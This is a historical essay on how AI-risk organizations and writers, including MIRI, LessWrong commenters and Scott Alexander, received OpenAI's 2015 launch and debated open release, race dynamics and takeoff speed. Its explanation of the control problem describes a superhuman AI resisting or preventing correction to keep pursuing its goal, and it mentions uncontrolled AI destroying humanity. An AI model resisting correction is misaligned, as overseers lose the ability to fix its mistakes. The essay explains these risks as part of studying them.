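# How AI-risk organizations and writers received OpenAI's launch in December 2015

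## What OpenAI announced, and who in the AI-risk community was watching

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that released ChatGPT in November 2022, began as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders, including the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Sam Altman, announced it on 11 December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges. They warned that AI could damage society and promised to share the laboratory's research with the world.

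By December 2015, a small network of research institutes, bloggers and forum members, the AI-risk community, had spent years arguing that AI more capable than people might threaten human survival. Musk and Altman had publicly said they shared this fear, and Musk was funding some of the community's research. The launch put the community in an odd position because both men were now backing a laboratory that meant to make AI more powerful and give the results away. Some members welcomed OpenAI, while others thought its openness might prove disastrous, or that another laboratory would only make everyone develop AI faster.

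### The announcement

In its launch post, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. Its nonprofit form was meant to serve that goal by letting researchers, who owed nobody a financial return, focus on how their work affected people, and by letting the organization build "value for everyone rather than shareholders".

Much of the post concerns how badly people have predicted AI. Researchers once expected that building a machine able to play chess would teach them how general intelligence works, but the result was a program that searches through a huge number of moves. More recently, deep learning had worked better than they expected. In deep learning, engineers design a flexible network and let data shape it, instead of writing a new procedure for each problem. The method had produced the best results yet in recognizing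 images, translating text and transcribing speech. The post concludes from this record that it is hard to predict when human-level AI will come within reach, and equally hard to fathom how much good or harm it could do. When it does come, the founders wanted "a leading research institution" to exist that would put a good outcome for all above its own interest. The plan to be a leading institution committed OpenAI to working at the front of AI development from the start.

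Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same job at OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, a deep-learning researcher who had worked at Google, became research director. The other founding staff were Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman, Pamela Vagata and Wojciech Zaremba. Musk and Altman were co-chairs. Pieter Abbeel, Yoshua Bengio, Alan Kay, Sergey Levine and Vishal Sikka agreed to advise. The donors were Altman, Brockman, Musk, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, Jessica Livingston, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys, and YC Research, an offshoot of Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that Altman ran. The news broke during NIPS, the field's main technical conference, in Montreal. According to MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, many researchers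 there were beginning to think about the long-term implications of their work, though the papers they presented had little to do with those implications.

The billion dollars was a commitment, and OpenAI wrote in the post that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI*, which draws on emails released later, Brockman and Altman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk argued for the larger sum to signal that the laboratory could compete with the technology giants, and he offered to cover any shortfall.

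The post is more careful about openness than its reputation suggests. Researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", but the post does not require them to. OpenAI would share its patents, "if any", with the world, collaborate freely with other institutions, and work with companies on new technologies. However, the post does not identify any kind of result that OpenAI would withhold, or specify who would decide.

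In interviews, the founders gave both stronger and weaker versions of the promise of openness. Altman told an interviewer that "any of the work that we do will be available to everyone". In an interview published later that month in *Inside OpenAI* (Fan, 2015), Karpathy was asked about an algorithm that might lead to superintelligence. He compared the case to CRISPR, the gene-editing method whose dangers had just prompted a conference in Washington, and answered that "we'd have to talk about it". He explained that sharing was the default, but that OpenAI had no obligation to share everything, and in that sense its name was "a misnomer". There were therefore at least three versions of OpenAI's openness in December 2015, and the strongest got the most attention.

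### The founders' case for openness

Musk and Altman gave the fullest public defence of their reasoning in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy for Backchannel, an online magazine. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the best-known attack on that reasoning, quotes the interview at length.

When Levy asked whether OpenAI's technology could surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected it would. The case for openness therefore assumes that somebody will build a very powerful system. Altman had written privately to Musk in May, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, that if AI was coming anyway, someone other than Google had better build it first. The open question is how many people will hold such a system. Musk described two schools of thought, one favoring many AIs and the other a small number, and said that many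 was "probably" better.

Levy then asked whether OpenAI would empower a "Dr. Evil" who picked up its work and used it. Musk called it an excellent question that the founders had debated quite a bit. Altman compared the situation to ordinary society, where most people are good and together they can contain the bad ones. He argued that if everybody has AI, a great many AIs will work to stop the occasional bad actor. But if one AI were vastly more powerful than anything else, he said, nothing could counteract it if it malfunctioned or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Musk made the same point in a line highlighted in The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), saying that the best defence against misuse is to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

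This argument is better than its critics sometimes admitted. It doesn't depend on trusting any particular owner, including OpenAI. Constitutions divide power for much the same reason, since nobody can tell in advance which ruler will turn out badly. The argument covers accidents as well as crimes, because Altman's lone AI might go "off the rails" without anyone intending harm.

In remarks reproduced by Elektor Magazine, Musk also hoped for a future in which "each person is essentially symbiotic with AI", as opposed to a large central intelligence that people would regard as separate from themselves. People already think of email, social media and phone apps as extensions of themselves. If AI develops the same way, its aims will be those of the person using it, and AI as a whole will be about as good or as bad as humanity. The launch post expressed the same idea in its phrase about AI as "an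 extension of individual human wills".

The last part of the case was about the risk of a few companies controlling AI. Altman said that because OpenAI had no shareholders to enrich, it could do what its founders thought best for humanity, and that its work would be usable by everyone "instead of usable by, say, just Google". Karpathy made a rough expected-value argument. If there is a 1 percent chance of something "crazy and groundbreaking" happening in AI, he reasoned, then multiplying that chance by the consequences of a few for-profit companies having a monopoly on the technology gives a product that "starts to sound scary". The 1 percent was only an illustration, but the argument shows that a person could support OpenAI for safety reasons while thinking the danger unlikely.

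Fan asked Karpathy whether any of this was distinctive, since Google had just released its machine-learning software, TensorFlow, and Facebook was supporting a similar package, Torch. Karpathy replied that these were research tools and "tiny specks" of what the companies knew. He said company labs published many results, partly because so many of their staff came from universities, but kept much secret and had no strong incentive to share it. Fan also asked whether OpenAI was comfortable being the field's gatekeeper, and Karpathy called its position a "lesser evil" that was still bad.

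The founders' case depends on defenders armed with AI being able to keep pace with attackers armed with AI, and on people being able to direct the AIs they own. Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, disputed the second assumption within the week, arguing that controlling the first superintelligence at all would already be a triumph.

### Who was watching

Three institutes were central to the AI-risk community. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did what it called basic research on key technical questions about smarter-than-human AI, so that others could design systems that serve human interests (MIRI 2016). Nate Soares took over as its executive director in June 2015. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied humanity's long-term prospects, with AI among its main topics. The Future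 of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014 and based in Boston, did less research itself and instead organized conferences and open letters and gave out grants.

Much of the argument took place online. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, started LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and decision-making, in 2009, and its members had been discussing dangerous AI ever since. Alexander's post on OpenAI on his personal blog, Slate Star Codex, drew 798 comments. Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some had concluded that reducing the risk from AI was among the best ways to do that, and they debated it on the Effective Altruism Forum.

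These were small operations. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to effective altruism, put the yearly budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each. A week before the launch, four universities had announced the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with $15 million over ten years, and MIRI reported it as major news. OpenAI's pledge was about a thousand times MIRI's annual budget. If OpenAI spent just 1 percent of it in a year, that would be about five times what MIRI and FHI spent together.

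But the community did have influence, most of it recent. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that an AI far beyond human ability could be the last thing humanity builds unless its makers solve some hard problems first. In November 2015 The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reported that admirers compared *Superintelligence* to *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book that helped start the environmental movement, and that Bostrom had become something of a sage in Silicon Valley. Musk had recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter.

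FLI's first conference, in Puerto Rico on 2–5 January 2015, brought the worry to the people who build AI. In *2015*, FLI's review of its year, Conn (2015) counted about 80 participants from AI research, industry, economics, law and ethics. By Conn's account, few AI researchers had thought much about safety beforehand, and by the end almost everyone present had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands more signed later. Conn was writing for the organization that ran the conference and had an incentive to describe it as a turning point, but the signatures are on record. They show agreement that safety research was worth doing, though a researcher could sign without believing that AI might kill everyone.

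Musk attended, and at the end announced a $10 million gift to FLI for a worldwide research programme, which Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, described as aimed at keeping AI beneficial to humanity. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015), which had Musk as an adviser, said that most of the money would go to technical work. FLI received nearly 300 applications and in July named 37 teams to share a first round of $7 million. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell, added to Musk's money. One grant, of £1 million, went to FHI and CSER jointly for technical and policy research. The University of Oxford (2015), in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, predicted that the money would make FHI the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI. Musk's new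 laboratory, OpenAI, launched five months later, in December, and FHI's staff had to decide what they thought of it.

Altman had fewer formal ties to the community and had been blunter in print. His *Machine intelligence, part 1*, published in February 2015, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other dangers, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to destroy every human in the universe. Galef (2015) relayed with some pleasure, in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, that Altman had told a conference audience in June that a president ought to commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. Altman also said he had invested in a company doing such research, and joked that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

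OpenAI's founders had other contact with the AI-risk community before the launch, so its members could not attribute the founders' choices to never having heard the arguments. Sutskever spoke at an FLI dinner for the press in June. Musk sat on a panel with Bostrom and Soares at an effective-altruism conference that summer. At about the same time, Altman hosted a dinner in Menlo Park to discuss starting an AI laboratory. According to Timelines Wiki, the guests included Paul Christiano, who was already writing about how to keep advanced AI under human control. Soares also talked with Altman and Brockman while they were assembling the team.

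### The ideas they brought to it

Readers of Bostrom shared a vocabulary that outsiders mostly lacked, and the disputes about OpenAI are hard to follow without it.

A hard takeoff is a jump from weak to superhuman AI so fast that people have little time to test it or respond. Alexander's example is an AI that is about as clever as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February is solving famous mathematical problems and building a ring around the sun. In a slow takeoff, the same progress takes years or decades, so people can correct their mistakes. Altman's picture of many AIs restraining one another depends heavily on the speed of takeoff, because if one system can leap past all the others in a month, the others may not be able to restrain it.

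The founders hoped for a multipolar outcome, a future in which many AIs, or many owners of AIs, hold comparable power, rather than one dominated by a single AI or owner. Elektor Magazine's *OpenAI* contrasted centralized with distributed superintelligence. It repeated the founders' reason for preferring the distributed kind, which was that a single superintelligence would hugely favour whichever state or corporation owned it.

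The control problem is how to make a very capable AI do what its makers intend and accept correction when they have made a mistake. Computers follow their instructions, which can differ from what the programmer meant. In ordinary software, somebody notices the error and patches it. A system cleverer than its makers might be able to prevent the patch, and might have a reason to if the patch would stop it from reaching its existing goal. People who took this problem seriously considered Levy's question about Dr. Evil premature, because it presupposes that Dr. Evil could get the AI to do what he wants.

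Race dynamics are the pressures on competing developers to cut safety work to avoid being overtaken. Because testing takes time, even a careful developer may reason that if it stops to test, a less careful rival will finish first. A new, well-funded competitor can add to that pressure even if its founders mean well, unless it persuades the others to slow down or adopt its standards.

Finally, the community distinguished capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, from alignment research, which tries to make them pursue what people intend. One project can do some of both, and people still disagree about where to draw the line. Still, the community could use the distinction to ask how much of each any new laboratory planned to do. OpenAI did not answer that in its launch post, but Karpathy told Fan that OpenAI was "not currently actively working on AI safety", and much of the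 research it had in mind looked conventional.

### "As is possible safely"

One sentence in the launch post addressed safety directly, and it exists in two versions. It says that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and, "in the spirit of ...", widely distributed. Three days before the launch, Musk had told the other founders that people would quote the post's opening lines everywhere.

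The announcement's sentence about distributing AI now ends "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" on OpenAI's own page, which is still dated 11 December 2015 and has no note of a revision. MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015), which Soares posted on the day of the launch, quotes it as ending "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced* for FLI, and the blogger Patrick Durusau (2015), in *Introducing OpenAI*, reproduced the whole text that day with the "safely" ending. AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015), published on 12 December, also has it, as does MIT Technology Review.

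The date of the change is uncertain. Fortune (2019) quoted the complete sentence in its shorter form, so OpenAI had made the edit by July of that year, but it may have done so much sooner. The Kurzweil Library's report, dated 11 December 2015, and Alexander's post of 17 December both have "as possible". Neither is good evidence of the page's wording that day, because each used an ellipsis to join the phrase to another part of the launch post, and the Kurzweil Library put the two parts in the wrong order. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if both had dropped the same two words by accident, so OpenAI more likely than not made the edit within the first week. Its page gives no reason for the change.

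The longer version calls for AI to spread as widely as is safely possible, while the shorter one sets no safety limit. Without "safely," the announcement contains no form of the word "safe," although it still includes the remark about damage to society. The word had returned by June 2016, when OpenAI (2016) described its mission as building safe AI and spreading AI's benefits as widely and evenly as possible. Fortune (2026) found much the same language in the organization's filings for 2016 and 2017. By then the goal was to distribute AI's benefits rather than AI itself, and a laboratory can do that without letting anyone else have the system.

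Nobody outside OpenAI could have known in December 2015 that this was coming. Soares wrote MIRI's welcome while the longer sentence was on the page, and Alexander attacked the shorter one six days later.

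## The case for welcoming OpenAI, from MIRI and hopeful LessWrong readers

MIRI welcomed OpenAI on the day it launched. Soares's post for MIRI was a roundup of good news from the first 11 days of December, ending with OpenAI as the biggest item. It also covered the Leverhulme Centre and the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, an offshoot of FHI and CSER that was hiring its first researchers. MIRI's own news was that the mathematician Scott Garrabrant would join its research team the next day and that its winter fundraiser had nearly reached its first target. Alongside this other news, OpenAI looked like one more sign that work on AI safety was growing.

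Soares wrote that in their talks Altman and Brockman had "expressed a keen interest in making sure that AI has a positive impact", and looked forward to collaborating with them. Soares was also "excited to see OpenAI joining the space" and "optimistic" that its arrival would lead to "promising new AI alignment research in addition to AI capabilities research". In 2021, Soares struck out the sentence containing these remarks as potentially misleading.

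Soares's post contains very little argument. He didn't discuss open release or ask whether a new laboratory would speed AI up. His evidence was that MIRI knew the people in charge and they seemed to care about good outcomes. That is some evidence in OpenAI's favor, but it falls well short of a research plan. Soares also had a practical reason to be gracious, since a cold public reception could have damaged the relationships through which MIRI hoped to influence OpenAI.

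Still, the hope was reasonable given how little alignment research anyone was doing. MIRI (2015) had described itself to donors on 1 December as the only organization specializing in long-term technical AI safety research. Its core research team had five people, and Garrabrant was about to join. Even a handful of OpenAI staff working on alignment could add substantially to the field.

MIRI's next newsletter, published on 3 January (MIRI, 2016) and reprinted by the Future of Life Institute (2016), gave the launch only one item under "News and links", after a magazine article about AI safety researchers. The item reported that Altman and Musk had brought together leading AI researchers to form a $1 billion nonprofit, and it linked to the interviews with Karpathy and the co-chairs. Unlike MIRI's earlier response, it expressed no excitement and didn't mention collaboration, but newsletter items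 are short, so this isn't good evidence that MIRI had changed its mind. The next month's issue (Future of Life Institute, *MIRI's February 2016 Newsletter*, 2016) linked to OpenAI's question-and-answer session on Reddit and noted that Yudkowsky had joined in.

By the summer, MIRI had built closer relationships with people at six research groups, including OpenAI, according to its *2015 in review* (2016), written by its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon. Bourgon thought these ties would help MIRI share its results and draw talented people into alignment. The review also described plans for 2016 and a joint grant with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, but it reported no joint project with OpenAI.

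### What hopeful readers argued

LessWrong members gave fuller reasons for hope than Soares had. One of them posted a link to the announcement on 11 December, and the discussion ran to 49 comments. The same announcement drew 376 on Hacker News, a technology forum run by Y Combinator, according to Karpathy's *HN Time Capsule*, a later archive of the site's front pages. The LessWrong comments can't show what the AI-risk community as a whole believed, because they were few, some were jokes, several were by the same people, and they came only from those who felt strongly enough to write. They are useful for their arguments, most of which met an objection within a few replies.

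An early commenter doubted that OpenAI would speed up "Friendly AI" (Yudkowsky's term for AI with goals that are good for people) relative to AI as a whole, since it planned to do a lot of deep-learning research and give the results away. The commenter added that OpenAI's founders didn't seem to know what they were doing. After another member objected to treating disagreement as a sign of incompetence, the commenter softened the charge, saying that the strategy might be counterproductive.

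Others wondered why OpenAI's founders had started a separate nonprofit. Altman had talked so much about AI safety in the preceding months that one reader had been sure he was arranging to fund MIRI. A commenter answered that OpenAI filled an empty niche, because several think tanks already worked on AI safety but no nonprofit was building AI. The commenter counted MIRI among the think tanks, saying that its work was abstract, its results were hard to measure, and it had no clear research agenda leading to a safe AI that anyone could use. A new organization would also give its founders control and let them hire researchers they believed in.

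The complaint about MIRI was partly unfair, because MIRI had published a technical agenda at the start of 2015. But the agenda concerned basic theory, such as how a system should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not had time to prove, and how to build a system that doesn't resist correction. MIRI later admitted that it had made no big breakthroughs on the second problem in 2015. It was also arranging for outsiders to review its research program, so it evidently accepted that its own judgment of its progress was not enough.

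OpenAI could fill a gap in the market for AI laboratories without making AI safer, which is the problem with the niche argument. On second thought, the puzzled reader saw that MIRI wanted strong AI to be safe when it arrived, while OpenAI was trying to make it arrive sooner. A nonprofit laboratory helps only if it builds AI more carefully than the companies would have, or gets them to be more careful.

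A more original argument was that a billion dollars would do little by itself to speed AI up. Deep learning was probably short of skilled researchers rather than money, given how much technology companies were already spending on it. If so, OpenAI would have to hire most of its researchers from other laboratories or universities, because money can't produce experienced researchers overnight. They would do roughly the same work at OpenAI as they would have done elsewhere, and the field would move at about the same pace. The new laboratory could then speed AI up only by connecting researchers better and making their work more open.

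This is a good reply to anyone who thought $1 billion would buy $1 billion worth of faster progress. But the argument makes a large exception for openness, which was OpenAI's most prominent promise and what worried the critics. It is also more persuasive over two years than over twenty, because high salaries and a famous laboratory attract students to a field, and in time those students become the experienced researchers who had been scarce.

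The same commenter answered part of this. OpenAI's founders seemed anxious to avoid an AI arms race, and preventing one might justify some extra speed now. The commenter compared e^x with 2 + x. If x is time, 2 + x represents steady progress with a head start, and e^x represents progress that keeps accelerating, as it might in a race. The first is larger initially (2 against 1 when x is 0), but the exponential overtakes it soon after x reaches 1, and the gap then keeps growing. The comparison is only an illustration, and it assumes that OpenAI would calm the race, whereas other critics expected a new competitor to make it worse.

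The hope closest to Soares's own was that ties to MIRI would affect what OpenAI built. If the two groups worked closely together, safety researchers could influence how AI systems were designed and which lines of research were pursued, while those choices were still open. Safety research might then gain on AI research in general, even if both sped up. Someone linked to Soares's post as evidence that the collaboration was coming, and a member who had doubts about OpenAI was reassured to hear that MIRI was in touch with its founders. But another member asked whether anyone knew OpenAI's technical staff and could introduce them to the latest safety work, which suggests that the ties didn't yet reach far beyond the leadership.

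One member offered a political explanation for why safety was not more visible in OpenAI's plans. A billion-dollar project with such famous backers would look like an attempt to seize power unless the founders talked a lot about openness and sharing. Recruiting someone from the AI-risk community, or writing a mission statement more focused on safety, would have made it harder to attract so many supporters. If so, the promise of openness was partly diplomacy, and the founders might be more careful in private than they sounded in public. Another commenter thought the promise was easy to reverse, because the software licences OpenAI seemed likely to use would not oblige it to publish everything if that came to look unwise. In that case, MIRI might one day persuade OpenAI to withhold something dangerous. However, if the founders could not emphasize safety while recruiting supporters, they might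 find it no easier once they had a laboratory full of people who had joined to build AI and publish it.

Several of these hopes depend on OpenAI being good at AI research, and one commenter's case centered on this. Other scientists can usually tell whether work in mathematics or physics is good, but a donor to AI safety can fund people working on the wrong things for years and never find out. The commenter thought this problem was crippling MIRI, and that OpenAI could avoid it by building AI and leaving safety alone at first. Everyone would be able to see its successes, which would sustain the organization and attract the best researchers. The commenter considered attracting them half of what OpenAI needed to do.

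The commenter also identified the plan's main flaw. If Musk and Altman held a false belief about AI safety, no experiment could show them that it was false. To contribute to safety, they would eventually have to hand control to people with better judgment about it, and they had no reliable way to identify those people. The commenter did not discuss a further problem. A laboratory that attracts researchers by building impressive AI will fill up with people who want to build it, and nothing in the plan would make them switch to safety later.

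Early evidence supported the hope more than that objection would suggest. In June 2016, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote that most earlier discussion of the risks had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that concerns needed grounding in real machine-learning research. Within about six months of the launch, then, OpenAI staff were publishing on safety in the practical style that some LessWrong readers found lacking in MIRI's work. But OpenAI was only one of the four institutions, and Google, a company with shareholders, was another. The paper shows that people who build AI could be interested in making it safe, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI was the reason.

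In the most ambitious argument on the forum, one member defended the multipolar outcome that the founders wanted, a world with many AIs. If researchers fully solved the control problem, the member reasoned, this world would work out much like one with a single good AI, since the AIs could bargain and trade on behalf of their owners. If researchers solved it only in part, many AIs might even be safer, because a single AI that was almost right could make its mistakes permanent, while tens of thousands of AIs, each serving a different person's values, might together cover most of what people care about.

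The replies pointed out that this depends on at least some of the AIs having the right goals. If they all have the wrong goals, their cooperation with one another does nothing for people. And if alignment is much harder than building a generally intelligent machine, then a large number of such machines built at around the same time will all have the wrong goals. Another member doubted that power would stay spread out, because whoever owned the most processors could run the most AIs. Open release makes the problem of shared error worse, because people who start from the same published system will inherit the same flaws, and their AIs will be less likely to make up for one another's mistakes.

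### Whether to keep giving to MIRI

One donor on LessWrong asked whether OpenAI's launch had made it more important to give to MIRI immediately instead of waiting. The best answer came from someone who considered two possibilities but did not know which was true. If OpenAI and MIRI were doing the same work, a gift to MIRI had lost most of its value, because the first dollars spent on a problem usually achieve more than later ones, and OpenAI had just supplied a great many dollars. But if OpenAI was going to speed AI up without much thought for safety, the two organizations were complements, MIRI's research would be needed sooner, and it was more important than ever to give a lot of money quickly. They added that if human-level AI was more than 30 years away, enthusiasm for AI would probably collapse before then, and donors might do well to save some money for that time.

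The evidence available that month, including Karpathy's admission that OpenAI was not actively working on safety, favored the second possibility. A faster timetable makes MIRI's work more urgent, but it also makes slow theoretical research less likely to be finished in time to be useful, so donors did not necessarily have reason to rush to give.

One reader compared the founders' plan to protecting the world from bioweapons by giving everybody bioweapons, but conceded that this was not entirely fair. The same reader reported increasing their quarterly donation to MIRI by 5 percent of their income. Another found it ironic that MIRI was collecting tens and twenties in its fundraiser while a fortune went to a laboratory whose commitment to safety was unproven.

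The targets for MIRI's winter fundraiser ranged from $150,000, enough to hold steady, to $6 million, which MIRI expected would make it "a qualitatively different organization" able to try other approaches to alignment. OpenAI's pledges were more than 160 times the highest target. In the comments on Soares's *MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser* (2015), supporters announced gifts of $89, $200 and $250, and a poker player known as Ferruell offered to match donations up to $50,000.

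According to MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016), 175 donors gave $351,298 over the month. MIRI later put the total at $328,148. Both figures are well above the $250,000 average for its winter fundraisers over the previous five years, though short of its second target of $450,000. MIRI had raised just under $150,000 by 11 December, so more than half of the money must have arrived after OpenAI's launch. That makes it unlikely that donors were abandoning MIRI for OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the launch encouraged them to give. Many people give to charity at the end of the year, and the matching offers gave them another reason to do so.

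Peter Thiel, a large donor who supported OpenAI, ended his donations to MIRI in 2015. MIRI cited this as one reason its returning donors gave less that year. It did not connect his decision with OpenAI, and he may have made it before anyone had planned OpenAI.

In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, the blogger Hoffman later argued that OpenAI could cost MIRI money even if the two did entirely different work. Hoffman thought that OpenAI, by presenting ordinary AI research as a route to safe superintelligence, drew attention and funds away from groups working directly on the problem, such as MIRI and FHI. Hoffman expected those groups to have more trouble raising money in the long run. The LessWrong donors had assumed that people could tell the two kinds of work apart. MIRI's main 2016 fundraiser brought in $589,248, its second-highest total up to then but about $160,000 less than it had hoped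 for.

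## Scott Alexander's argument against open release

In "Should AI Be Open?", published on Slate Star Codex on 17 December 2015, Scott Alexander assumed that OpenAI would give away whatever it built, as Altman had told Levy, and argued that this might lead to human extinction. Some LessWrong readers were more hopeful and expected OpenAI to hold back anything dangerous.

### The home-made atomic bomb

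The essay begins with H. G. Wells, whose novel *The World Set Free* (1914) predicted atomic bombs small enough to carry in a handbag. Alexander imagines that some rich and educated people of the time take the idea seriously and worry that the first country to get the bomb, say America, will rule the world. In 1920 they pool their money and start their own Manhattan Project. They learn that a bomb needs uranium, which is so scarce that one country or alliance could control the whole supply. This makes a monopoly look even more likely, so their physicists work overtime and discover a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T Ford. But unless the builder gets it exactly right, the bomb usually goes off on the workbench and destroys the hemisphere. The backers declare victory over monopoly and send instructions to every household in the world, and within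 a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

Nobody in this story means harm. The backers solve the problem they set themselves, since no country can monopolize a bomb made from car parts. But they mistakenly focus on who will use the weapon, although the main danger is an accident.

Alexander's story also assumes a good deal about the bomb. Once the physicists can do without uranium, the scarce ingredient, anyone with instructions can build one, and a botched bomb destroys half the world. A supporter of OpenAI could agree that the backers in the story were fools and still deny that AI is anything like their bomb, so Alexander spends most of the essay arguing that it might be.

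### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander thought that Levy's Dr. Evil was the wrong villain, and he proposed two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and will test an AI for as long as it takes to be confident in it. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and just wants to finish first. (The name "Dr. Good" seems to be a pun on the mathematician Irving John Good. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* credits Good with first pointing out, in 1965, what might happen when machines start to boost their own intelligence.)

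Alexander argues that Dr. Amoral would win any fair race, because skipping the tests saves years. He writes that the hope had always been for an unfair race, in which the best researchers would see what was at stake and join Dr. Good, putting that team far enough ahead to have time for testing. Open release would remove that lead. If Dr. Good's team discovers the basic principles of AI and wisely waits to build anything dangerous, but puts the principles on the internet, Dr. Amoral can download them, run them on a supercomputer, and use the work of Dr. Good's talented recruits without taking any of their precautions.

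Alexander called this the "Bostromian" view, and Bostrom had helped to develop a mathematical model of such a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The variable e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

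In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With μ and e both set at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 1/2, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five teams settle on 1/5, which gives an 80 percent chance.

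Alexander's argument is closest to the version in which every team can see how capable the others are. The leader then chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second-place team, so a smaller lead means less safety. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. Open release would probably make Δ smaller, because the second team could start from the first team's results.

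However, Armstrong and colleagues didn't model open release. They also suggested that teams might reduce enmity by sharing technologies or discoveries, and in their model less enmity always means less danger. OpenAI's founders could therefore have cited the same paper in favor of openness.

### The most careless person in the world

Alexander mainly argues that open release lets the most careless person in the world set the speed of AI research, because everyone can always use the existing designs to the full and the most careless person will always do so first.

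That person may not have to be careless. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group of N people who want only the common good, any of whom can take some step alone. Each person estimates how good the step would be, with some random error. If p is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one example, the step has a true value of −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, so a single person gets it wrong about 16 percent of the time. The chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50 percent with four people and about 97 percent with twenty. The person who acts is the most optimistic member of the group, and open release would enlarge the group from a few laboratories to anyone with a big enough computer.

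Bostrom and colleagues give a real case that resembles Alexander's parable. Until the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. The staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that this secrecy let a small elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny, a motive much like Musk and Altman's. They worked out the mechanism and published it. No catastrophe followed, and a reader who wanted a hydrogen bomb still had to obtain the materials and build it.

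*The Unilateralist's Curse* suggests that it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong to publish. A later critique, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that the paper also concedes that history doesn't clearly support its advice against acting alone. People who ignore the cautious majority sometimes turn out to be right, so Alexander needed reasons for thinking that AI in particular was too dangerous to give away.

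### What the argument needs

Alexander didn't number his premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI may go through a hard takeoff.
2. The control problem may be hard, so a superhuman AI may well be dangerous unless its makers prepare and test it at length beforehand.
3. If a careful laboratory publishes what it knows, somebody careless will be able to build and run the AI before the laboratory has finished testing.
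4. The harms that openness would prevent are much less bad than human extinction.
5. So AI laboratories shouldn't practice open release.

Alexander's argument only required the first two premises to be likely enough that the extra risk of extinction outweighed the good openness would do if AI turned out to be slow and manageable. He originally made the stronger claim that we live in the fast and dangerous world, but later changed it to a question.

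The table shows where openness helps and where it harms on his account.

| | Control is easy | Control is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Openness helps. Many people own AIs of about the same power, and nobody can dominate the rest by owning the only one. | Alexander doesn't treat this case separately. He expects that in a slow takeoff people could probably adjust their AIs until they cooperated. |
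| **Fast takeoff** | Openness harms. Whoever runs a powerful AI first might defeat a government before it could react, so Dr. Evil becomes a real danger. | Openness may be fatal. Dr. Amoral runs an untested AI, and nobody has time to correct it. |

OpenAI's plan therefore makes good sense in only one of Alexander's four cases. He should have given more attention to the case of a slow takeoff with a hard control problem, because people might then learn a lot from one another's published failures.

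### Why AI might improve suddenly

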